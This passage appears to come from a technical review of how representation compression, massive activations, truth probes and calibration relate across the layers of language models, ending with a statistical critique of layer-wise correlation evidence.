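The correlation adds little to the theorem, which already shows that a dominant first token must lower the entropy. It also does not show how much of the fall in entropy the first token causes. To test this, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted what the MLP adds to the first token in the first layer of LLaMA3 8B, then ran the rest of the model as usual. The first token's vector stayed within twice the length of the others, no attention sinks formed, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

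This model is an outlier in the correlation analysis because its first token's representation has a very large norm in almost every layer and there is little change between layers. The ablation is therefore better evidence for this model. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activation builds up in stages. Deleting one stage reduced the compression, and deleting all of them eliminated it. The results for attention sinks were less consistent, since in some models the sinks persisted after the compression was gone.

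It is harder to tell whether massive activations account for the whole fall. The paper gives the values for LLaMA3 8B in bits, but elsewhere it labels the plotted quantity normalized entropy, which runs from 0 to 1. A text of 100 tokens can have up to 6.6 bits of entropy. If the 0.5 is in bits, the tokens are still strongly compressed after the ablation, and something other than massive activations must be responsible. If it is normalized, they have about half of the maximum entropy.

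### Consequences for truth signals

If a massive activation causes matrix entropy to fall over the same layers in which a truth probe improves, the fall does not show that the model extracts truth by compressing the text. Entropy would have fallen just as far if the vector that the probe reads had stayed the same. When the first token is a fixed marker, its vector is also identical for true and false statements, so it cannot carry the truth signal.

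The raw entropy is also measured on vectors that the next layer does not use directly. Llama and similar models rescale every token's vector to the same length before each block. In the ten-token example, this restores the entropy to 2.30 nats.

A useful control is therefore to equalize the lengths of the token vectors before measuring compression. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) studied 14 models on 12 sets of questions with fixed answer choices. Its main measure is effective rank, the exponential of matrix entropy, computed after subtracting the average token vector from every token vector. In all 14 models, the rank fell to a low point in the interior of the network and then rose again. This measure does not equalize the lengths, so one very long vector could produce such a low point by itself.

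A study that equalizes the lengths should do so before it subtracts the average. In the ten-token example, the long vector dominates the average, so subtracting the average leaves the other nine vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. Equalizing their lengths afterwards does not change their directions. Eliasof also uses centred cosine, a comparison measure that subtracts the average and normalizes each token vector. If the subtraction comes first, one long vector would still register as compression.

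The argument about massive activations applies to matrix entropy within a text, but it does not explain the falls in intrinsic dimension that Cho and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues reported, which are the main evidence for the compression view. Both groups estimated dimension from the vectors of each text's last token, which excludes the first token. A massive activation on a delimiter could matter if the texts ended with one. But if it added nearly the same large values to every last-token vector, the distances between those vectors would hardly change, and neither would the estimated dimension.

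The ten-token example also leaves out attention. In a real model, the other tokens attend to the first one, so removing its massive activation can change their vectors in later layers. The entropy ablation did not test whether removing the activation would also change a truth signal.

### Does the compressed phase have a function?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do not regard the low entropy as a mere artefact. They propose that massive activations divide the network's work into three phases:

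- Up to about 20 percent depth, attention spreads widely and tokens exchange information. In some models this phase lasts only one layer.
- From about 20 to 85 percent, the first token dominates. Attention sinks largely stop the exchange, which prevents the tokens from becoming too alike, and the model processes each token's content in compressed form.
- From about 85 percent, the other tokens' vectors approach the length of the first. Entropy recovers, and many heads attend to the current token or the one just before it, refining the prediction of the next token.

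They support this account by comparing next-word prediction with multiple-choice questions. To measure prediction at each layer, they projected the layer's output onto the vocabulary. On encyclopedia text, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, fell from more than 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end. In several models, the drop was steepest in the third phase. On multiple-choice questions, the larger models' accuracy stayed mostly flat until 40 to 60 percent of the way through the layers, then rose steeply.

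For the second kind of task, which uses the internal vectors as summaries of the text, they trained linear classifiers on each layer for the same question sets. The classifiers did best on the middle layers. Middle layers also did best on the 32 tasks from Skean and colleagues' study, where vectors from between 25 and 75 percent depth beat early and late ones by 10 to 20 percent. They conclude that compression helps when a task needs only the main content of a text, while generation needs the detail that returns in the later layers.

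The match between phase and performance is weak evidence for that conclusion. The compressed phase covers about two thirds of the network, so almost any performance peak near the middle falls inside it. A stronger test would remove the massive activation and check whether the middle layers become worse summaries. The ablations instead measured entropy, attention sinks and the length of the first token's vector.

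Other work suggests that massive activations, if they have a function, serve attention. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports that models with explicit trainable attention biases do not form massive activations, which implies that the activations substitute for the missing biases. Sun and colleagues found that changing where the model rescales its vectors can suppress massive activations while leaving attention sinks in place, and that either can be removed without harming language modelling. A model can therefore work without massive activations if it is trained without them from the start, though a model that already has them may still rely on them.

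This study uses no truth probe, and it measures confidence as the entropy of the next-word distribution at each layer. That entropy falls fastest towards the third phase, so the models become most confident about the next word while the token vectors are spreading out again. One would expect the opposite if low matrix entropy directly produced output confidence.

### Meaning becomes clearer after the low point

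Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, also question whether the most compressed layers are the most useful. They tested whether a model's vectors reflect meaning or just wording. Each test used an original sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor. In one example, the original describes a child holding a spoon and looking at a cupcake. The paraphrase describes the same scene in another order, while the distractor reuses the original's words but has the child looking at the spoon and holding the cupcake. A layer passes if its vectors for the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to its vector for the distractor.

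The models included Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained specifically to represent similarity of meaning. Success often dipped in the middle layers with averaged token vectors, and usually stalled or rose slowly there with last-token vectors. Both kinds of vector separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably only in later layers, after matrix entropy had begun to rise. Even then, they often failed on sentences like the one about the spoon.

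Both wording and meaning were weakly represented between about 40 and 60 percent depth, although the middle layers might be expected to lose wording and gain meaning. Linear probes identified the input word least accurately in the middle of the network, and scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity also dipped or stalled there. Grouping and reranking tasks did not show this dip.

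These results conflict with the middle-layer peaks that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found on tasks from the same benchmark collection. Differences in the models and the selection of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Averaging over tokens could also contribute. If the average includes a first token with massive activations, all sentence vectors point in nearly the same direction, and how far each departs from it depends partly on how many other tokens the sentence contains. A paraphrase often differs in length from the original, while a distractor with a few swapped words usually doesn't, so the distractor could appear closer to the original for reasons unrelated to meaning.

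That cannot be the whole explanation, because a similar weak region appears in one of the similarity models. This model lets every token attend to the whole text, and its matrix entropy stays roughly constant across layers. For the benchmark tasks, Rizwan and colleagues used its last-token vector rather than an average. Middle layers can therefore represent meaning weakly without an entropy valley.

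The study did not measure truth or confidence. Some of its sentences state facts, but the test measures only which sentences lie close together. A layer could fail to distinguish the two spoon sentences and still separate correct from incorrect answers along a direction that contributes little to overall distance.

### A model without the entropy collapse

In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) trained models with wide early and late layers and narrow middle ones. The residual stream keeps its full width throughout, but a narrow layer reads and changes only some of the stream's coordinates. The rest stay the same until a wider layer reads or changes them.

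At 500 million parameters, this shape did better than constant width, steadily growing or shrinking widths, and a wide middle, which they had first expected to work best. They then analysed an ordinary and a variable-width model, each with 2 billion parameters and 40 layers. The variable-width model's narrowest layer was at 75 percent depth and had 30 percent of the standard width. That model reached a lower language-modelling loss, 2.726 compared with 2.751, with slightly less computation.

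In the ordinary model, normalized matrix entropy fell almost to zero in the middle layers. In the variable-width model, it declined early but never collapsed, and it stayed higher than in the ordinary model through the narrowest layer to the end. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, which covers the whole residual stream, including coordinates that the narrow layers leave unchanged. But a massive activation of the usual size would outweigh those coordinates too. The entropy bound implies that a text whose entropy stays high cannot have one token that dominates all the others.

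The comparison shows that good language modelling does not require the entropy collapse. However, it does not isolate the effect of removing the collapse, because the two models also differ in how they distribute parameters and which coordinates each layer can use.

Wu and colleagues did not test for truth or correctness either, but they projected each layer onto the vocabulary, which gives a form of output confidence. In much of the early and middle network, the variable-width model gave the actual next word a higher probability than the ordinary model did, and its predictions were less spread out. Near the end, the spread of its predictions shrank more slowly than in the ordinary model. A model can thus become confident about the next word in its middle layers without an entropy valley, although a word it predicts confidently may continue a false statement.

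## The view that truth signals come from compressing the training text

The fifth view is that truth signals come from learning to compress the training text. Language models learn by predicting text, and a model that predicts text well can also be used to store it in less space. If keeping track of which statements are true improves prediction, training should produce a truth signal regardless of how the dimension of the representations changes.

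### Compressing text and compressing vectors

If a model gives the next token a probability of $p$, a coding program can use the model to store that token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth takes three. Training minimizes the average number of bits per token, known as the cross-entropy loss, so it also minimizes the length of the compressed text.

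This data compression depends only on the model's output probabilities, whereas geometric compression is a fall in the intrinsic dimension or matrix entropy of the model's internal vectors from one layer to a later one. A model's predictions can improve while its representations spread out over more dimensions. In Pythia-6.9B, Cheng and colleagues found that the peak in intrinsic dimension grew as the model learned to predict text.

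"Emergence" is ambiguous in a similar way. A signal can emerge over training, appearing only in later snapshots of a model, or over depth, appearing only in the later layers of a single snapshot. An explanation of one kind of emergence may not explain the other.

### Why tracking truth can help prediction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that truth signals arise because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore predict the second one better.

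They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles labeled for whether each event happened. Of the labels marked as certain, 2.1 percent were false. Two events from the same article were both false 0.09 percent of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. However, labels of this kind record whether a text presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as false. The figures therefore show that denied events cluster, which is weaker evidence than a clustering of false statements would be.

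To study the effect in isolation, Ravfogel and colleagues generated texts of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". The attributes are either both correct, with probability $\rho$, or both random. "True" here means only that the data usually pair the attribute with that subject.

Suppose a model has memorized all the pairs and there are very many attributes. If it tracks whether a text is true, the second attribute costs nothing to store in a true text and $\log_2 |\mathcal{A}|$ bits in a false one, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of attributes. If it does not, it has to divide its probability between the two cases, and the average cost rises by

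$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

Encoding takes 1 extra bit when half the texts are true and 0.08 extra bits when 99 percent are. An internal truth signal therefore shortens the description of the data, but only slightly when falsehoods are rare.

### How one layer separates true from false

The model in this study has a single attention layer followed by normalization, which rescales each vector to a fixed length. In the simplest version, every token has its own coordinate, attention averages over the text so far, and training changes only one matrix, $W$. Let $e_x$ and $e_y$ be the input coordinates of a subject and an attribute. Let $u_y$ be the output coordinate that sets the score of $y$ as the next token, $g(x)$ the correct attribute of $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ the subject that $y$ belongs to. After training, $W$ acts on the two tokens as follows, with all four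 strengths positive:

$$We_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad We_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

For "France", the layer adds the output for Paris and subtracts France. For "Paris", it adds France and subtracts the output for Paris. In a true text, these contributions largely cancel. In "France Rome", nothing cancels, so the vector keeps four terms, with Paris and Italy added and France and Rome subtracted. Its squared length is larger than in a true text by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$.

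A linear probe cannot yet use this difference. Each vector is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute, so the vectors for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" add up to the same total as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". The probe's score is a weighted sum of a vector's entries, so both pairs get the same total score, and the probe cannot score both true texts above both false ones.

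Normalization changes this by dividing each vector by its length. Suppose all four strengths are 3 and the second subject is Japan. Averaging over three tokens reduces each contribution to 1. In a true text, the only entries that remain at the position of "Japan" are the score for Tokyo and a marker that is the same for every text, so the vector has length $\sqrt{2}$. In a false text, the four leftovers increase the length to $\sqrt{6}$. After normalization, the marker and the score for Tokyo are both 0.71 in the true text and 0.41 in the false one.

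Before normalization, the marker had the same value in every text. After normalization, a probe can detect truth from that entry alone. Normalization also changes the model's confidence, because Tokyo's score is lower after a false pair, which lowers its probability. With 20 subjects, 20 attributes and the scaling that Ravfogel and colleagues use, Tokyo has a probability of 94 percent after a true pair and 35 percent after a false one, where it ties with Paris, which is left over from the first subject.

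### Facts first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a version in which every part could change, including the attention and the token vectors. The training data had 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99 percent of the texts were true. Within the first 1,000 batches, the model memorized the pairs and predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, even in false texts. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute after a false pair. As in the simplified model, a linear probe performed at chance before normalization and succeeded after it.

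The order makes sense because the model can't detect that an attribute contradicts a fact until it has stored that fact. A higher share of true training texts delayed the truth signal, but it still appeared when only one text in a thousand was false. When all texts were true, the signal didn't appear, because the model learned to attend only to the current subject. When attention was fixed to a plain average, the signal appeared even if all texts were true.

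Small transformers with two to nine layers showed the same order on real sentences, such as statements about where people work. The researchers had built the training texts by grouping true sentences with true ones and false with false, so ordinary text may not have the same effect.

Evidence from large models is less direct. In statements about the language a person speaks, Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer about 4.6 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. When the preceding sentences were false, adding the difference between the average true and average false vectors at layer 11 tended to raise that probability. Both results fit the idea that the model carries information about truth from one sentence to the next.

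Ravfogel and colleagues used published snapshots of Pythia-6.9B to follow the model through training. They gave it a factual statement after other statements that were either all true or all false, then tested whether a probe could distinguish the two contexts.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC | Extra output entropy after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.383 | 0.001 |
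| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 0.242 | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 10,000 | 0.547 | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| 20,000 | 0.655 | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 60,000 | 0.772 | 0.802 | 0.421 |
| 100,000 | 0.835 | 0.818 | 0.479 |
| 143,000 | 0.875 | 0.831 | 0.518 |

The two phases overlap here, since the probe improves while the model is still memorizing facts. This may be because new facts keep appearing throughout a large model's training. The untrained model's AUC of 0.383 suggests that small changes in this column are noise.

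In Pythia, there was no evidence that normalization creates the separation, as the proposed mechanism requires. The signal instead became readable gradually over many layers. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possible way for a truth signal to arise, and they expect large models to use others as well.

### When falsehoods follow a rule

The false attributes in these artificial texts are random, but many real falsehoods belong to a system, such as a conspiracy theory or a discarded scientific theory. To compare the two cases, Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, trained models from scratch on worked solutions to mathematics problems, usually half correct and half incorrect. With random errors, each incorrect solution contains one plausible mistake at an arbitrary step. With coherent errors, all incorrect solutions to a given type of problem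 break the same rule in the same way, such as always replacing $a \times b$ with $a \times (b-1)$.

Krestnikov hypothesized that compression favours truth only when falsehood is hard to compress. Correct solutions follow from a few rules, whereas a model has to memorize random mistakes one by one. A coherent false system also needs only a few rules, so compression should not favour the correct system over it.

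The first results were consistent with this view. Each model received a problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and its accuracy was the share of problems on which it assigned the correct solution the higher probability per token. When the errors in the training solutions were random, accuracy was 83.1 percent, and it was still 66.7 percent when only a tenth of the training solutions were correct. When the errors were coherent, accuracy was between 47.2 and 52.6 percent in models of 3.5 million to 86 million parameters.

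In a revised version of the paper, Krestnikov identified a flaw in this test. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50 percent and each of ten different wrong answers 5 percent. The model has no overall preference for truth, yet the correct answer is more probable than any single wrong one, so it wins every comparison. Krestnikov therefore listed all the wrong answers the error generator could produce and measured the correct answer's share of the total probability. On this measure, a model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50 percent.

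By this measure, the preference for correct answers over random errors was much smaller than in the pairwise test. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 59.0 percent, compared with 77.6 percent in the pairwise test, on a corpus that gave each problem both a correct and an incorrect solution. It was 59.4 percent on a corpus that gave each problem only once. Smaller models showed a preference on only one of the two corpora, but the measure understates the correct share in small models. With coherent errors, the correct answer's share stayed at about 50 percent for the 86-million-parameter model.

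The evidence does not support the claim that a model's preference for the correct answer grows with the complexity of the false system. When the number of competing wrong rules rose from one to ten, the correct answer's win rate increased from 46.6 to 88.3 percent, but its share of the probability fell from 47.9 to 38.7 percent. The original test mostly measured the model's inability to predict which wrong answer would appear.

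Krestnikov then tested predictability directly in larger models. Each wrong answer came from a known family of possible errors, and the conditions differed in what determined which error was used. The table gives the correct answer's share of the probability, in percent.

| How the training data choose the wrong answer | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9 | 56.6 |
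| By a sum over all the numbers in the problem, which the models never learned | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| By three digits | 48.8 | not tested |
| By two digits | 49.2 | not tested |
| By one digit, which the models partly learned | 43.4 | 43.7 |
| By one coherent rule | 49.9 | 49.3 |
| No wrong answers | 97.2 | 99.0 |

The correct answer gains a few points when the wrong one is unpredictable and loses them when it is predictable. A share below 50 percent may reflect poorer arithmetic rather than a tendency to favor false answers. In the one-digit condition, the model with 474 million parameters still assigned the correct answer 65.1 percent of the probability when the only alternative counted was the wrong answer that would have appeared in the data.

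These results explain why a coherent false system removes the preference for true answers. If half the solutions follow each system, and nothing in a problem indicates which system its solution follows, a model minimizes its loss by giving each answer a probability of 50 percent. When false solutions made up 60 percent of the data, the model preferred the false answer in 72 percent of pairs. When they made up 80 percent, it preferred the false answer in 90 percent of pairs.

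An ideal predictor would also give the correct answer a 50 percent probability when the errors are random. The extra nine points therefore depart from the best possible prediction, probably because it is difficult to learn which errors can occur. Krestnikov now treats compression as an interpretation of the remaining contrast, because the experiments do not measure compression inside the model.

A model that loses its preference for correct solutions may still have a truth signal. If coherent falsehoods tend to occur together, the model can predict text better by tracking which system the text follows. A probe trained on correct and incorrect solutions could then detect that signal, even though nothing in the model would mark one system as true. Krestnikov examined only outputs, and Ravfogel and colleagues used only random falsehoods in their artificial texts, so neither tested this possibility.

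### Calibrated confidence over meanings

Training to reproduce frequencies should also affect how confident a model is. A model that gives a token a probability of 70 percent will lower its loss if it adjusts that probability to match how often the token follows. This explains calibration for single tokens, but it does not necessarily extend to whole answers, because an answer may have many phrasings and the training loss has no term for meaning.

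Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain how calibration could extend to meanings. They sample 50 answers per question and group them by meaning, as in semantic entropy. They take the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the samples as the model's semantic confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often the model is right.

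Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 70 percent on a set of questions but is right on only 60 percent of them. Multiplying the probability of every phrasing of its main answer by 0.64, and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, would lower its confidence to 60 percent. That would save about 0.03 bits per question. In general, let $c(x)$ be the semantic confidence for question $x$, and let $\tau$ be a function that sets the size of the correction at each level of confidence. The adjusted probability of an answer $z$ is

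$$\tilde p(z \mid x) \propto p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c(x))\, m(z)}$$

where $m(z)$ is 1 if $z$ has the main meaning and 0 otherwise. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such correction lowers its average loss.

The rest of the argument is less certain because it assumes that training removes any error the model could easily learn to correct. A language model writes one token at a time, so to apply the correction it has to estimate, before its first word, how likely its answer is to have each possible meaning. It can do this without knowing the correct answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect calibration wherever a model can easily learn to make this estimate accurately.

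Reinforcement learning can break this calibration because it has a different objective. If a model's best answer is right 60 percent of the time and training rewards only right answers, the model gets the most reward by always giving that answer. Its semantic confidence then rises to 100 percent while its accuracy stays at 60 percent. Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, also interferes with calibration. On a hard problem, the model can't predict its final answer until it has done the reasoning, so it can't apply the correction from the start.

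More than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters supported these predictions. The tests used school mathematics, competition mathematics and two sets of factual questions. Base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered with a phrase or a sentence. This was true even of models with fewer than a billion parameters, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy.

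Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Comparing three versions of Mistral-7B helps identify the cause. The base model and a version fine-tuned by next-token prediction were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences between pairs of answers, using direct preference optimization. This method replaces the next-token objective, as reinforcement learning does, though it is not strictly reinforcement learning.

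Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they used chain-of-thought. On school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often led the others by only a little. The same models were calibrated when they answered immediately, so mathematics itself was not the cause.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition about a model predicting its own answer by adding a small set of weights to five Qwen2.5 models. They trained these weights to produce the distribution of the model's final answers directly from the question. Across the five models and three answer styles, the cases where this worked well were also the well-calibrated ones. Most of the poorly predicted cases used chain-of-thought, so the test may partly reflect another effect of long reasoning.

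The theory predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training text. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues exclude TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Most of Cho and colleagues' evidence about the correctness signal comes from that dataset, so the theory can't explain those results.

### From training pressure to layer geometry

Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on internal vectors and plotted the main directions in which those vectors vary. The papers by Krestnikov and by Nakkiran and colleagues studied probabilities and written answers. None of the three studies measures intrinsic dimension or matrix entropy. Together, their results give reasons why training would produce a signal about truth or confidence, but they don't show that the signal becomes readable in a particular layer because representations compress there.

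The one-layer model is evidence against a necessary link between compression and truth signals. Its signal becomes readable at the normalization step, which removes only the length of the vector, so the signal does not require a large loss of dimensions.

Pythia's training history also separates the two kinds of compression. Its truth signal and its dimension peak both grew during training. Massive activations and low matrix entropy appeared around step 1,000, when the probe on the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still at chance. If that model followed the same schedule, most of its truth signal developed long after its token vectors had become compressed. These measurements come from different studies and texts, so they rule out simply equating the two kinds of compression, but not every connection between them.

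The one-layer model implies a geometric difference between true and false texts. In the worked example, vectors for true texts vary only with the second subject, because the contributions of the first subject and its attribute cancel. Vectors for false texts also vary with the first subject and its attribute, so they should form a higher-dimensional cloud. That would resemble the higher local dimension that Yin and colleagues found for incorrect answers within a layer of Llama-2.

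A direct test would train two models on the same facts and falsehoods, placing true statements together for one and mixing true and false at random for the other. If only the first model developed a truth signal but both had the same dimension curve, the curve would not explain the signal. If the curves also differed, that would be evidence that the pressure to predict text shapes both the curve and the signal.

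## What two curves over depth can show

Most of the evidence on compression and correctness consists of two curves over the same layers, one for dimension and one for the success of a probe or of the model's own prediction. Cho and colleagues report a correlation of −0.43 (p < 0.001) between intrinsic dimension and the probe's AUC across the layers of their models. Squared, this means that dimension is associated with 18 percent of the variance in AUC. They infer that dimension matters less than direction.

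### Layers are not independent observations

The p-value is the chance of finding a correlation this strong between two unrelated quantities, and the usual calculation assumes independent observations. The layers of one model are not independent, because neighbouring layers have similar residual-stream vectors and, late in the network, similar probe directions. Both curves are therefore fairly smooth, and each layer adds little information beyond the layer before it.

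A standard approximation converts a smooth curve into an equivalent number of independent observations. If neighbouring layers have a correlation of $a$ in one curve and $b$ in the other, then $n$ layers are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

If the correlation between adjacent layers is 0.9 in both curves, an invented but plausible value, the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B are equivalent to about 3.4 independent observations. This approximation assumes that the curves fluctuate around a constant level. These curves mostly rise or fall, so the equivalent number is even lower.

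The p-value depends heavily on how many independent observations the layers provide. A correlation of −0.43 has a p-value below 0.001 with 56 independent observations, and the eleven models have 310 layers between them. If each model counted as one observation, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.19, compatible with chance. The number of independent observations is probably between 11 and 310, so the published p-value overstates the evidence.

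The 18 percent figure has a different problem, because it mixes differences between layers with differences between models. In the GPT-2 table, average dimension (15.5, 19.1 and 23.6) and average AUC (0.685, 0.699 and 0.712) both rise with model size, but within each model one falls as the other rises. Pooling the 15 points gives a correlation of −0.82, which is weaker than in any of the three models separately. A linear correlation is also a poor summary for larger models such as Llama-3.1-8B, where AUC rises until the middle layers and then falls.

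A low pooled figure is therefore compatible with a close relation within each model. It also does not show that direction accounts for the other 82 percent, which includes noise, differences between models and any curved relation with dimension. Cho and colleagues call dimension "necessary but not sufficient" for good classification, but a correlation cannot establish that dimension is necessary.

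### A trend that both curves share

Any quantity that falls steadily through a network will correlate strongly with any quantity that rises steadily, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. The GPT-2 table is a good place to check for this because it gives both curves at the same five depths. The correlations below come from applying the ordinary formula to the values published by Cho and colleagues, who do not report these correlations themselves.

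| Model | Dimension and AUC | Depth and AUC | Dimension and AUC, after removing the trend with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −0.83 | +0.86 | +0.20 |
| GPT-2-Medium | −0.98 | +0.99 | +0.98 |
| GPT-2-Large | −0.99 | +1.00 | −0.93 |

Within each model, the correlation between dimension and AUC is far stronger than the pooled −0.43. But in all three models, depth alone predicts AUC slightly better than dimension does. GPT-2-Large's AUC correlates more strongly with GPT-2-Medium's dimension (−0.999) than with GPT-2-Large's own (−0.989). The two are separate networks, so the dimension of one cannot affect the signal in the other, and the −0.999 correlation reflects only a shared trend over depth.

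Subtracting a straight-line fit over depth from each curve removes the trend, and the remainders can then be correlated. In GPT-2-Medium, the line for AUC rises by 0.046 per quarter of the network, and the line for dimension falls by 6.0. At 50 percent depth, the AUC is 0.691 and the dimension is 18.3, both below the 0.699 and 19.1 that the lines predict. Both are also below their lines at 25 and 75 percent depth, and above them at the two ends. This pattern gives the correlation of +0.98, the opposite of what the compression view predicts.

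In GPT-2-Large the dimension curve also falls quickly at first and then more slowly. But its AUC rises quickly at first and then more slowly, so it is above its fitted line in the middle and below it at the ends. These opposite bends alone produce the correlation of −0.93. If two smooth curves each bend once, removing a straight line from each will nearly always leave remainders with a correlation close to +1 if the curves bend the same way, or −1 if they bend in opposite ways.

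AUC also departs from its line by less than 0.01 in both of these models, while the spread between rounds of testing is about 0.02 at the best layer. Correlating the changes from one depth to the next, another common way to remove a trend, gives similarly mixed results of +0.09, +0.95 and −0.83. Five points per model are too few to determine whether dimension and AUC are related beyond both changing with depth. The values do support the claim in the GPT-2 table's caption, which is only that compression and the encoding of confidence co-occur.

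More layers would help only if the curves had more distinct features. A sudden drop in dimension at layer 9 in one model and layer 20 in another, each followed immediately by a jump in AUC, would be hard to attribute to a general trend. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues related the length of the first token's vector to matrix entropy, both of which change abruptly. Intrinsic dimension in the residual stream, however, mostly changes gradually.

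### Where each study places the signal

In published results, the signal appears at points ranging from the peak of the dimension curve to layers well beyond it. If the signal depended on the curve, it should appear at about the same point on the curve in every study.

| Study | Signal relative to the dimension peak | Neighbours in the estimate | Text measured | How the study detected the signal |
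|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Well after: peak at 10–20% depth, best probe at 46–100% | 5 to 20 | Supplied correct and incorrect answers | Linear probe |
| Joshi and colleagues | Just after the peak in the MLP outputs | 2 to 40, in four estimates | Multiple-choice questions, before the answer | Vocabulary projection |
| Yin and colleagues | One or two layers after | 500 | The model's own answers | Local dimension as a score |
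| Wang and colleagues | At or near the first effective peak | 2 | The model's own answers | Small neural network |

The choice of models cannot explain the difference between the first and last rows, because both groups tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They also roughly agree on where the signal is. Wang and colleagues found the best layers in the middle of the network, and Cho and colleagues found them at layers 16 and 23 of 32. They disagree mainly about where dimension peaks. A peak at 10 to 20 percent depth would be around layers 3 to 6, whereas Cheng and colleagues, using ordinary prose, found that the high-dimensional phase in closely related models ran from layer 6 or 7 to about layer 20.

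The choice of estimator alone is unlikely to move the peak by ten layers. An estimate from two neighbours describes a much finer scale than one from 500, but Joshi and colleagues obtained similar curves from four estimates on the same vectors, using from 2 to 40 neighbours. That range covers every study in the table except Yin and colleagues', whose neighbourhoods contained a quarter of all the answers.

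The data could matter more, because Cho and colleagues pool a correct and an incorrect answer to each question into one cloud, so a vector's nearest neighbour may be the other answer to the same question. One unusually close neighbour lowers the estimate. With 20 neighbours and a true dimension of 12, halving the distance to the nearest one reduces Levina and Bickel's estimate to about 8.3. In the early layers, the last token's vector depends largely on the last word, and the two answers often end differently. In later layers, the vector draws on the whole text, including the shared question, which could bring the two answers closer together. If so, the pairing would lower the estimates in later layers and make dimension appear to peak early. Estimating the dimension again with only one answer per question, as Wang and colleagues used for their own estimates, would test this.

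The location of a peak can also depend on which component is measured. Joshi and colleagues describe a sharp peak in the MLP outputs, while the other studies measured the vector that a layer passes on. That vector is the running sum of what the layers add, so it need not peak at the same layer as the MLP outputs.

Finally, the studies detect different things and mark different points on the curve. A small neural network may succeed at an earlier layer than a linear probe, and vocabulary projection may succeed at a later one. Joshi and colleagues also look for the steepest rise in accuracy, while the probe studies report the layer with the highest score. The AUC for Llama-3.1-8B rises up to layer 16, so the steepest rise must come before the highest-scoring layer.

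Whether the signal comes before or after the peak can depend on which peak is chosen. On some datasets, Wang and colleagues found the overall maximum near the output, and the signal comes before it. We can't tell from these results which part of the dimension curve matters. That would require varying the estimator, data, component and detector one at a time on the same model.

### Picking the best layer

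Several of these comparisons depend on a "best layer", and choosing it introduces its own bias. Suppose a probe has a true AUC of 0.90 at each of 32 layers, and each measured AUC has a random error of about 0.01. If the errors are independent, the highest measured AUC will be about 0.92 on average. Reporting it would overstate the probe's performance by 0.02, because a layer is more likely to be chosen if its random error is positive. If the errors are correlated enough to behave like those of only four independent layers, the excess is only 0.01. Dependence between layers therefore reduces this bias, although it makes the published p-value too low.

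Cho and colleagues chose each model's best layer by its average AUC on the test questions, then reported the AUC at that layer. They argue that this leaks no information because the probe never trains on the questions that test it. Although this keeps the test questions from affecting the probe's weights, they still determine which layer the researchers report.

The usual remedy is nested cross-validation, in which an inner round of testing selects the layer using only the training questions and an outer round measures performance on held-out questions. Cho and colleagues ran this kind of check and found a difference of +0.005 for Qwen2-7B and −0.026 for GPT-2-Large. The main text describes the check as covering the choice of both layer and subspace size, but the detailed procedure lists only subspace sizes. The comparison figure also comes from a subspace fixed at eight dimensions, so selection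 does not inflate it. GPT-2-Large does best with three dimensions, which may be why the fixed choice scored lower. The check therefore gives little information about the bias from selecting a layer.

An error of 0.01 or 0.02 hardly affects the finding that probes can detect correctness, since the reported AUCs run from 0.80 to 0.97. It matters more for locating the best layer. If several neighbouring layers perform almost equally well, chance decides which one scores highest, and so also affects the measured distance from the dimension peak to the best layer. Repeating the selection on resampled sets of questions would show how much the best layer varies. A reported peak at 53 percent depth would then become a range, perhaps 40 to 65 percent.

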